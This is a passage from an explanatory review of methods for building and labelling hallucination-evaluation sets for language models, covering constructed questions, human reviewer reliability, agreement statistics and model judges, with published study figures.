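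### Questions the documents cannot answer

Unanswerable questions take less work to label. If nothing in the documents bears on a question, any specific answer is almost certainly unsupported, so the reviewer mainly has to distinguish answers from refusals.

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, generate six kinds of request that a system should not simply answer. Each request lacks essential details, rests on a false premise, makes no sense, or asks for something harmful, a format the system can't produce, or facts missing from the documents. For the last kind, software extracts key phrases from the documents and collects recent news articles about them. A model writes a question from each article, and a check confirms that the passages retrieved for that question don't answer it. Three of the researchers reviewed samples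 of the requests and judged that 92% fitted their category.

Liu and colleagues made harder questions by combining two to six passages, at least one from outside the collection, so that some questions were partly answerable. Systems built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all since superseded, responded acceptably to only 23 to 28% of them. Between 12 and 19% of the responses contained the correct answer anyway, which the researchers attribute to knowledge from training and regard as a flaw in the questions. In a faithfulness test, this result is useful because the model stated something its source did not support.

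Both methods check each question only against the passages that a search returns. If the search misses the right document, an answerable question ends up in the unanswerable set. Someone who knows the documents well should read a sample of the questions.

### Missing, altered and conflicting passages

The team can also skip the search and choose the passages itself. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, put the same questions to three small open models under four conditions. The five passages included the right one, included it among distractors, left it out, or contained a copy altered to support a wrong answer. Because the questions stay the same, any change in behaviour comes from the passages. Unlike deleting support for an existing sentence, this method gives the model a chance to detect the gap.

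Setiawan told the models to decline if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of questions when the right passage was missing, but 41.6% on average when given the altered passage. Only 532 of 1,000 questions allowed a clean substitution, and 13% of the 200 substitutions that Setiawan inspected were still faulty, usually because the new name referred to the wrong kind of thing.

Setiawan counts every answer based on an altered passage as a failure, but many of those answers are faithful to the passage. Across the five set-ups tested (three prompts, and two that added a second check), 59.6% of these answers repeated the planted falsehood, which the passage did support. The likely hallucinations are the 4.3% that gave the original correct answer and the 36.2% that gave something else. An insurer that used this test to measure faithfulness without separating these groups would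 more than double its count of likely hallucinations.

Teams need to decide in advance how to label answers when source documents conflict. Suppose the insurer's collection holds both the current policy and last year's, which had a limit of 30 days for empty homes. The old policy supports an answer of "30 days" and the current one contradicts it. The team might require the system to use the current policy or mention both. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, 2025) offers 176 ways to alter a context so that refusal becomes the right response. Even the best models tested chose correctly less than half the time on tasks with several documents.

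Length is easier to vary. The insurer can put the same clause among five passages, then fifty, and see whether errors increase. It can also write questions that take several passages to answer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, such questions lowered the share of acceptable responses.

### Generated questions and real ones

Generated questions are a convenient substitute for real ones, and several recent studies have compared the two. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty on 1,851 questions generated by Google's NotebookLM and 322 that students submitted in a survey.

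| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Pages that answer the questions | 165 | 53 |
| Questions with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five results | 82 to 90% | 53 to 55% |

The third row matters most for hallucination. Nearly half of the students' questions needed live or personal information, or were too vague to match to a page. The chatbot should often decline such questions or ask for details, and the generated set had none. Kucia and Gawlik did not count hallucinations, so the effect on the hallucination rate is unknown. The students may also have written unusually short questions because they were filling in a survey.

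They also report that the generated questions favoured the wrong search method. One method scored 89.6% on generated questions and the other 84.9%, but on real questions the first scored 52.7% and the second 54.5%. The gap on real questions is only three out of 165, so the methods were effectively tied there. The first method was also slower, so if the university had relied on the generated questions, it would have chosen the slower method for no benefit.

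In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared real queries to the Danish national encyclopedia with three generated sets of 1,000 queries each. They conclude that over 90% of generated queries seem to need help from a language model before the search, compared with 27.8% of real ones. These two figures appear to measure different things. The first seems to be the share of generated queries for which the assisted search found something, while the second is the share of real queries for which an ordinary search found nothing. The generated sets range from 21% to 38% by the second measure, on either side of the real figure.

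A narrower result from the same study is more reliable. One set of generated keyword queries averaged 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real queries. Model assistance raised the share of queries with any search result by 32.9 percentage points in that set but by only 14.2 points for real queries, so making generated questions shorter evidently does not make them realistic.

Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether generated questions at least rank systems in the same order as human questions do. Two of their four datasets contained questions users had asked internal chatbots at Pegasystems, a software company. Generated and human questions mostly produced similar rankings of four search settings, but often produced different rankings of five language models, even on an automatic measure of faithfulness. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and was also one of the five models. *Towards Understanding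 Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that systems based on GPT-4 had an advantage on queries written by GPT-4, though only in one test collection. A team choosing between two models should have a third write the questions.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch, which most organisations could do in a week. A company with a support desk already has such questions. For *WixQA* (2025), a model condensed real support conversations into question-and-answer pairs. Experts then tested each answer by following its instructions, and kept 200 pairs.

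### Enrichment

Constructed inputs may still produce too few errors to study. Enrichment deliberately raises the share of errors so that reviewers find more of them per hour. One method is to run weaker models on the same inputs.

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. A model reads a description of the problem and writes a mathematical formulation and the code to solve it. The researchers count an output as hallucinated if the formulation misrepresents the description or the code departs from the formulation. They ran 13 models on 484 problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 outputs.

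They left out some stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because these would have made too few errors on such easy problems. Harder problems would have caused more errors, but experts would have needed much longer to label the outputs. Among the models they kept, the share of hallucinated outputs ranged from 14.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6% for Qwen3-4b, with 33% overall. To find 100 hallucinated outputs, a reviewer would have to read about 670 outputs from Kimi-K2.5, but only about 300 from all the kept models combined.

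The experts were necessary even though every problem had a known numerical answer, because an automatic check of the answers would have missed more than a quarter of the errors. Of the 2,084 hallucinated outputs, 580 still produced the right number, for example because the model had dropped a constraint that didn't affect the answer in that instance.

An enriched set no longer shows how often the deployed system hallucinates. The 33% rate depends on which models the researchers chose, and a company that uses one of the excluded models would presumably see a much lower rate. The errors may also differ in kind. Qwen3-4b alone produced a fifth of them, so a detector can improve its score by catching the mistakes of a very small model that the company would never deploy. Reporting results separately for each model makes this visible.

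The other method is a prefilter, which selects outputs that are likely to be wrong, as the word-overlap filter did for TRIVIA+. A team can run a lightweight detector over its own system's outputs and send reviewers the most suspicious ones. The errors then come from the deployed system, but the set lacks those that the filter missed. If the team also labels a random sample of the outputs that the filter did not select, it can estimate the overall error rate on the full set of inputs. Teams that use weaker models can't make this correction, because the deployed system did not write the outputs.

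## Human review and how reliable its labels are

People have to confirm the errors in an evaluation set, however the team obtained them. Reviewers check whether a dose planted as an error is really wrong, label the answers to test questions, and read samples of real notes. The team then scores its system and its detectors against the reviewers' labels. If reviewers miss most of the hallucinations, the system looks safer than it is, and the team counts a good detector's correct flags as false alarms.

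### One protocol in full

Before review starts, a team has to decide what unit to label, what written instructions to give, who will review, how many reviewers will read each item, who will settle disagreements and how to grade severity. Asgari and colleagues describe these choices in detail for their 450 notes, most of which a model wrote from the same 25 mock consultations.

A doctor checked each sentence in the note for supporting evidence in the transcript. If there was none, the doctor labelled the sentence as a hallucination, gave it a type and explained the choice in free text. The doctor also went through the transcript sentence by sentence, looking for relevant facts missing from the note. To save time, the reviewing software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document.

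Fifty doctors took part and were paid £5 per note. The researchers trained the early recruits one to one, then switched to a short online course with a quiz that doctors had to answer correctly before starting. Two doctors labelled every sentence, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled their disagreements. If both doctors received £5 per note, the first round of labels cost about £4,500.

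The doctors graded a hallucination as "major" if it could change diagnosis or treatment, as the phrase "no known drug allergies" might in the ramipril note. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%).

The researchers then rated the risk from the major errors, using a method adapted from medical-device certification. The method combines the worst plausible harm, on a five-level scale, with the likelihood of the error. The lowest likelihood category is for errors that occur in fewer than 1% of notes, but an experiment with 25 notes can't show that an error is that rare. Even if none of the 25 contains a given error, its true rate could be as high as 11%.

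All the authors worked for Tortus AI when they wrote the paper, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's own product, so the company had an interest in a low hallucination count. Senior clinicians on its internal team also made the final decision on disputed sentences. The paper doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed, or how many disputed hallucinations the senior clinicians rejected, so readers can't tell whether the company's interest affected the count.

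The overall rate of 1.47% also pools 18 experiments with fairly different setups. In one, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. Another used a different public dataset, and in a third, a model revised a note that already contained errors.

Errors that both doctors miss are a more basic problem, because they cause no dispute. If each doctor independently catches a share *r* of the hallucinations, together they catch 1 − (1 − *r*)². If each catches 80%, together they catch 96%, and the published rate is nearly right. If each catches 50%, together they catch 75%, and the true rate is about 2.0%. If each catches 20%, together they catch 36%, and the true rate is about 4.1%.

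### Errors that reviewers miss

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found a figure of roughly one fifth for medical chatbot answers, which may seem low for trained reviewers. The study is about factuality. The chatbots had no source document, so reviewers had to check the answers against medical knowledge, which is harder than checking a note against a transcript.

The MDHJudgments dataset contains 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of these, the prompt told the model to insert a factual error. The first-pass annotators were eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They labelled each answer in sections, which were usually paragraphs or list items. Of the sections that contained a claim, 1,741 had at least two annotators. The annotators all agreed that 6 of these sections contained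 an error and that 1,333 did not, and they disagreed about the other 402.

Cecil and Freedman then asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the sections and collected 834 for adjudication:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Annotators found an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

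Every section went to a medical expert, who answered from existing knowledge, and to a fact checker, who had to look for published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact checkers in 596. In a small share of the rest, two adjudicators of the same type disagreed.

These verdicts changed the scores completely. The table shows how one first-pass annotator and GPT-5 performed against different reference labels.

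| Reference labels | Labels being scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% (5 of 6) |
| First-pass labels plus medical experts' verdicts | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| First-pass labels plus fact checkers' verdicts | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| First-pass labels plus medical experts' verdicts | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
| First-pass labels plus fact checkers' verdicts | One annotator | 75% | 20% |

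GPT-5's output was the same in each of its three rows. Almost all of its flags counted as false alarms when scored against the unanimous labels, but the adjudicators upheld most of them. A hospital that tested this judge against its own reviewers' labels might have rejected it for flagging errors the reviewers had missed.

Medical expertise did not help the first-pass annotators find errors. Measured against the medical experts' verdicts, first-pass recall was 12% for the medical experts, 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so the comparison is rough. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts may have relied on memory because, unlike the other two groups, they did not have to find a source for each answer.

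The exact figures are doubtful, partly because GPT-5 helped choose which sections went to adjudication. The reference labels therefore include errors that it found but not errors that another model might have found. To measure how much this raised GPT-5's score, the researchers ran GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without adjudicating any new flags. Against the medical experts' verdicts, median recall fell to 67% for GPT-5 and was 59% for Gemini, with precision just above 80% for both. These recall figures are still about three times that of one annotator. Adjudicators also never saw the sections in which neither the annotators nor GPT-5 found an error, except for the 35 where the prompt had asked for one. Some of the sections they never saw probably contain errors, so all the recall figures in the table are probably too high.

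The medical experts who adjudicated the labels also used a broader definition of error than the first-pass annotators. The annotators were told that checking references was not part of the task, whereas the experts were told to count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Among the sections in which the experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. The annotators therefore had no instructions to look for some of the errors they missed.

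The form may have influenced the medical experts too. In 65% of their initial judgments, they said the section contained an error. Those who saw no error, or said they would need to do research, then read the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators and judged the section again, following the form's instruction to do so "assuming the comments are correct". This added 20 percentage points, so nearly a quarter of the experts' error verdicts depended on comments they were instructed to accept. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, an annotator's recall would rise only to about 27%.

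The same problem may affect other datasets. MedExpert is a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman took 124 sections of it for which GPT-5's labels differed from the published ones. In 65 of these, only GPT-5 had flagged an error, and medical experts confirmed 51 (78%). In the other 59, only the original annotators had flagged one, and the experts confirmed just 32. This suggests that MedExpert has some false alarms as well as missed errors, although its annotators had focused on harm to patients. One of the new errors was about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, which hardly matters, but another was about how much bleeding is normal afterwards, which might.

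Overall verdicts are even less reliable. In MDHJudgments, most of the longer answers that annotators rated as fully accurate had an error in at least one section. If a hospital asks doctors whether a whole note is acceptable, they will probably miss errors that they would have noticed by checking each sentence.

### Agreement when errors are rare

Most studies don't have adjudicated labels to measure recall against, so they report how often reviewers agree. Two first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments gave the same label 85% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15.

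James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict. In this invented example, two reviewers label 1,000 sentences in each of two sets:

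| | Errors are rare | Errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 4 | 484 |
| Only reviewer A flags | 16 | 16 |
| Only reviewer B flags | 16 | 16 |
| Neither flags | 964 | 484 |
| Percentage agreement | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 3.9% | 50% |
| Alpha | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| A's flags that B also made | 20% | 97% |

In the rare-error set, each reviewer flags 2% of sentences. They disagree on 3.2% of sentences, which is hardly better than the 3.9% expected if they flagged at random. Their high percentage agreement comes almost entirely from sentences that neither flagged. Both reviewers flagged only 4 of the 36 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

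Researchers sometimes attribute a low alpha to uneven labels, which is partly right. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports 83% agreement and an alpha of 0.15 for ratings of faithfulness, and includes the agreement figure because of known problems with chance-corrected measures on such data. Two reviewers who each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have an alpha of 0.80 if half the sentences were hallucinated, but 0.57 if only 2% were. False alarms can also lower alpha, just as missed errors can. If the reviewers' specificity were 95%, alpha would fall to 0.23 at 2% prevalence, although each would still catch nine errors in ten.

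James also describes Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more stable when one label is rare. AC1 is 0.97 for the rare-error set, which would falsely reassure a team. Publishing the four counts is safer because readers can then see how often reviewers flagged the same sentence.

Clinicians show a similar pattern. Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had 31 clinicians, nearly all physicians, assess the same 30 summaries. On a typical question about whether the content was correct and complete, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer. Across all questions, including ones about layout, the median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. Kappa is similar to alpha but designed for two reviewers. Agreement was weakest on medication, which also had the most hallucinations.

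Some studies report much higher agreement. For *GRACE* (2026), pairs of trained annotators judged whether steps in a model's reasoning were faithful to its context, and reached a kappa of 0.82. The researchers had picked texts on which model judges disagreed, so errors were probably more common than usual, which would raise kappa. In *FAITH* (2025), financial experts reached 0.905 when deciding whether spans of text from company filings were "answerable", a narrower question than whether a statement is hallucinated.

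Agreement also doesn't show that labels are correct. Two doctors who both assume that a normal examination took place will both accept an invented one. TRIVIA+ measured correctness more directly and found that each of its trained annotators was right about 77% of the time.

### Missed errors and real ambiguity

Some disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully, because the instructions don't specify how much outside knowledge a reviewer may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, created separate labels for these cases in VeriGray, a set of 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. If *D* is the document and *E* is knowledge of the outside world, a sentence *s* is "Out-Dependent" when

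*D* ⊭ *s* and (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s*.

The document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. In one example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket would accept this, while others would find no support for it. In the ramipril note, "takes an ACE inhibitor" would get the same label.

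A separate "Ambiguous" label covers sentences with more than one reading. One summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

In VeriGray, about 14% of sentences are unfaithful, 8% depend on outside knowledge (labeled Out-Dependent) and fewer than 1% are Ambiguous. A team would therefore report a hallucination rate of about 22% if it counted Out-Dependent sentences as hallucinations, and about 14% if it didn't. If reviewers give these sentences their own label, the team can calculate both rates and choose a rule later.

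Annotators can disagree about a sentence that isn't ambiguous. VeriGray takes its documents from an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, whose annotators had disagreed about a claim that a golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one. For VeriGray, Ding and colleagues relabelled the claim as a clear error, because the record was for five holes-in-one by all the players combined that day. Some of the original annotators had probably misread the article.

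Reviewers of advertising must also decide how much exaggeration to allow. If a hotel is fifteen minutes from the sea, one reviewer might find "steps from the beach" misleading and another might find it harmless. In *HotelCheckSpan*, Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood (2026) labelled errors in hotel summaries as "Incorrect", "Misleading" or "Not Checkable". They found that reviewers who agreed about a summary as a whole could still disagree about which words were wrong and which label applied. A study that reports only agreement on whole summaries will not show this disagreement.

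Inexperienced reviewers add to the problem. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), another study of hotel descriptions, had crowd workers mark errors. It took precautions but still describes the quality of the marked spans as "less-than-satisfactory". The researchers used the labels anyway because they could not produce enough themselves.

### Correcting text instead of marking it

Reviewers may find more errors if they have to fix them. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, with help from either Google or GPT-4o. Four people rewrote each answer. The researchers treated the deleted words as hallucinated and compared them with the spans Mu-SHROOM's original annotators marked.

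| Share of annotators who had to agree | Tokens per answer, marking spans | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Agreement on individual tokens, uncorrected for chance, was also higher for rewriting (76%) than for marking spans (46%). A likely reason is that someone writing the correct date has to look it up, while someone marking text can skim past the error. People also seem to agree more on what to replace than on where an error begins and ends.

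The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original annotators could consult only Wikipedia, and up to six of them labelled each answer, which makes unanimity harder to reach than with four. This study also concerns factuality, and Mu-SHROOM's creators selected answers that seemed to contain errors. Rewriting might help less with clinical notes in which almost every sentence is correct.

Deleted words can be true, too. In one example, when asked for the director David Sandberg's first film, a model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of the film the model had named, which did win the Palme d'Or. A reviewer has to check the deletions before using them as labels, as with clinicians' edits.

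Rewriting took each person about four minutes per answer. It suits a small test set where the team also wants corrected text, for instance to use as clean examples for planting errors.

### Details that studies leave out

Anyone reusing published labels needs to know how the reviewers worked, but papers often don't explain this. Schmidtová and colleagues checked 64 human evaluations of hallucination for ten basic details, such as the definition, the guidelines and the number of annotators, and found that only eight reported all ten.

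| Missing information | Evaluations, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Measures to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| The screen or form that annotators used | 34 |
| Any agreement figure | 27 |
| Guidelines | 18 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
| Definition of hallucination | 5 |

Only six evaluations were known to have given annotators examples, which are probably the quickest way to explain how much inference to allow. Of the evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and 2 low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement often leave the figure out, partly because peer reviewers may hold it against them. A team that compares its alpha with published ones may therefore think its annotators are unusually bad when they are fairly typical.

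### The price of each safeguard

A second reviewer doubles the amount of reading and finds some of the errors the first missed. The overlap between their flags also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. In the rare-error set above, each reviewer flagged 20 sentences, and they agreed on 4. If every flag is correct and the reviewers work independently, the set contains about 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 errors, of which they have found 36. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to notice tends to be hard for the other. False alarms would make the estimate too high.

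Adjudication takes little work when the adjudicator reads only disputed sentences, here 32 of 1,000. It removes false alarms and shows where the instructions are unclear, but it can't catch errors that both reviewers missed. To find those, the team can also send the adjudicator a random sample of sentences that nobody flagged. Cecil and Freedman did not do this, and they acknowledge they don't know how well adjudicators agree on ordinary text.

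Adjudicators can also be expensive and inconsistent. The medical experts in that study earned $130 an hour. Two experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of just 0.05. Fact checkers earned $30 an hour and agreed 67% of the time. A team can label sections "disputed" when adjudicators disagree, and calculate its results with and without those sections.

Requiring evidence makes labels easier to check. For each sentence they labelled unfaithful, VeriGray's annotators had to quote the relevant part of the document and explain their reasoning, so a colleague can review the label in seconds. Ding and colleagues found that locating evidence was the slowest part of the work. Like Asgari and colleagues, they used software to highlight likely passages, which could mislead a reviewer who reads only the highlighted text. If a patient says "5 mg" and later corrects it to "10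 mg", the software may highlight only the first statement, and the reviewer may accept the wrong dose.

Model suggestions are probably the most cost-effective way to find additional errors. In MDHJudgments, one pass by GPT-5 found more than three times as many errors as one annotator. Ding and colleagues used models later in the process, after people had labelled every sentence. Five model judges checked all the sentences except those labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, and the annotators looked again wherever any judge disagreed.

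Reviewers may accept a confident suggestion that is wrong. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge this risk, but they made it worse by instructing the medical experts, on the review form, to assume that the comments were correct. A safer form would record the reviewer's verdict before and after showing a suggestion, and keep both. The team can also attach false suggestions to 50 sentences that it knows are supported. If reviewers accept 15 of them, the team should expect many of the model's mistakes to end up in its labels. Testing the same model against those labels would then count the mistakes as correct answers.

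## Model judges as labellers

Many teams skip the human reviewer and use a model's verdicts as the labels. A model judge is cheap enough to run on every note a hospital produces. Whether its labels are good enough depends on how the team sets up the judge and uses the labels.

### How a judge labels a note

A judge that works claim by claim first has a model split the output into statements that make sense on their own. It then compares each statement with the source and gives a verdict, ideally quoting the words it relied on. For the invented ramipril note, three of the ten verdicts might look like this:

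| Claim | Evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has no fever | "but no fever" | Supported |
| The patient takes ramipril 5 mg once daily | "Just ramipril, 5 mg once a day" | Supported |
| The patient has no known drug allergies | None | Unsupported |

Software then combines the verdicts, usually by labelling the whole note hallucinated if the judge finds any claim unsupported. This rule compounds the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the rule will mislabel 18% of faithful notes with 10 claims and 55% of those with 40.

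*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with an annotator who labelled all 492 sentences in 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. At 10%, about two-fifths of five-sentence summaries would have at least one disputed label.

A judge can also read the whole output and give a single verdict, which is cheaper. Chen and colleagues used this method on TRIVIA+, their set of natural errors. They gave the judge an article, a question and an answer, and instructed it to reason step by step before choosing "hallucination" or "no hallucination". They allowed it to accept reasonable inferences from the article.

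### Choices that change the labels

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. Qwen-2.5 72B averaged 67.4% with one prompt for judging whole summaries and 75.3% with another.

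MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector, scored higher when it checked whole summaries (73.5%) than when it checked separate claims (71.2%). The much smaller HHEM-2.1 did slightly better on separate claims (67.1%, against 65.8% on whole summaries).

The judge's prompt also has to specify the kind of error the labels are meant to capture. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. A judge told to flag anything that isn't in the short reference answer will reject an answer that adds a true detail. On answers from a Llama model, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.306 with this kind of prompt and 0.779 with a prompt about factual correctness, close to the 0.808 between two people. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed far less, so the effect of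 the prompt also depends on the judge.

In clinical notes, a model judge told to look for false statements might wrongly pass a sentence that is medically correct but that nobody said in the consultation.

The judge also needs the same source as the model that wrote the output. If a system wrote an answer from ten passages and the judge sees only three, the judge will flag statements that the other seven support. Judges are also less accurate on long sources, even when they see the whole source. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 as a judge was 0.722 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.621 for longer ones. The transcript of a ten-minute consultation can easily exceed 5,000 characters, though current models may handle length better.

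The categories in the rubric affect both the labels and the apparent agreement. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a model judge and a human annotator sorted statements about places into four categories, with a kappa of 0.685. Merging these into "acceptable" and "error" raised kappa to 0.74. But the "acceptable" group combined statements based on the supplied text with statements the model had recalled from general knowledge. Merging therefore counted 88 cases as agreement even though the annotator had labelled the statement as based on the text and the judge had labelled it as recalled. Measuring faithfulness requires that distinction, so the higher kappa would be misleading.

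Teams often adjust a judge's prompt until its labels match a human sample, which can produce a prompt that works only on that sample. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a prompt tuned with DeepSeek on 540 labelled outputs and checked on another 108. On the new outputs, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi, another model using the same prompt, stayed at 0.71. Without the extra 108 labels, the researchers could not have known which judge would remain consistent with human labels on new outputs.

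### A judge's labels as the answer key

A team with no human labels may test its detectors against labels from a model judge. To measure the effect of this, Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label TRIVIA+ with the prompt described above, and 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones. They then scored four detectors against both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
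|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples (few-shot) | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

All four detectors are about equally good when scored against the human labels, but against the judge's labels the few-shot judge looks nearly perfect and far better than the fine-tuned detector. This is because the few-shot judge is almost the same as the judge that produced those labels. It uses the same prompt plus three examples, and probably the same model, since the labels are exactly as accurate as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge in the main results.

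The number of errors that the answer key and the few-shot judge share can be calculated from their accuracy figures. Per 1,000 responses, the key is wrong on 251 and the judge on 262. Because there are only two possible labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 70 responses. Both are therefore wrong on (251 + 262 − 70) ÷ 2, or about 222, and the test counts all of these as correct answers. The fine-tuned detector shares only about 105 of its 273 errors with the key, so the test counts far fewer of its errors as correct.

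The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose even though its accuracy fell. The judge's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 48% of responses as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the human labels, and a higher share of hallucinations tends to raise F1.

Random mistakes in an answer key instead lower the measured score. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the few-shot judge's measured F1 fell to 0.613. Because label errors can shift scores in either direction, a team can't assume that imperfect labels make its results conservative.

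As with faulty planted errors, the judge's labels did much less harm in training. On human-labelled test data, the fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.643 after training on the judge's labels and 0.663 after training on human labels.

Using several judges helps less than it seems, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to checking a claim against a source. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

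effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had only 2.2 effective votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

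Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on ordinary notes. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models and a different kind of judging model make some of the same errors, so a team can't count on mixing kinds of judges to remove them.

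### An ordering agent that passed every test

A judge can also describe a problem that the people who need to know never hear about. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

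The judge scored only three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the reply. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 conversations in a larger set of 220. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of those conversations under "brand voice" because no other category fit better.

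The notes and scores had no effect on the gate. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule in the test software. All 220 conversations passed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects, but the rubric and the gate discarded its findings. Their evidence that the judge detected defects is the weaker part, because they sorted its notes by keyword and did not check whether each one described a real defect. Two people separately read 80 conversations without seeing the notes, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, so many of its notes may have been false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note might have been too strict to use.

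Most of the confirmed defects were not failures of faithfulness. For example, the agent might place an order before the customer confirmed it, or ignore an allergy mentioned halfway through the conversation. Some were closer to faithfulness failures, such as listing an item that was not in the cart. A test driver generated the conversations and favoured difficult situations, so the results don't show how often real customers had these problems.

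A hospital could easily make this design mistake. If a judge scores notes for completeness, tone and format, an invented allergy has no category of its own and may only slightly lower the completeness score. The rubric needs a separate field for unsupported statements, and whoever approves a new version of the system needs to see that field.

### Judges that matched people

Other studies found that model judges did about as well as people when people did part of the work first. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of ten models on discharge summaries for 30 hospital patients at Stanford. Senior physicians first chose three facts per patient that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. The jury then voted on whether each generated summary contained each fact.

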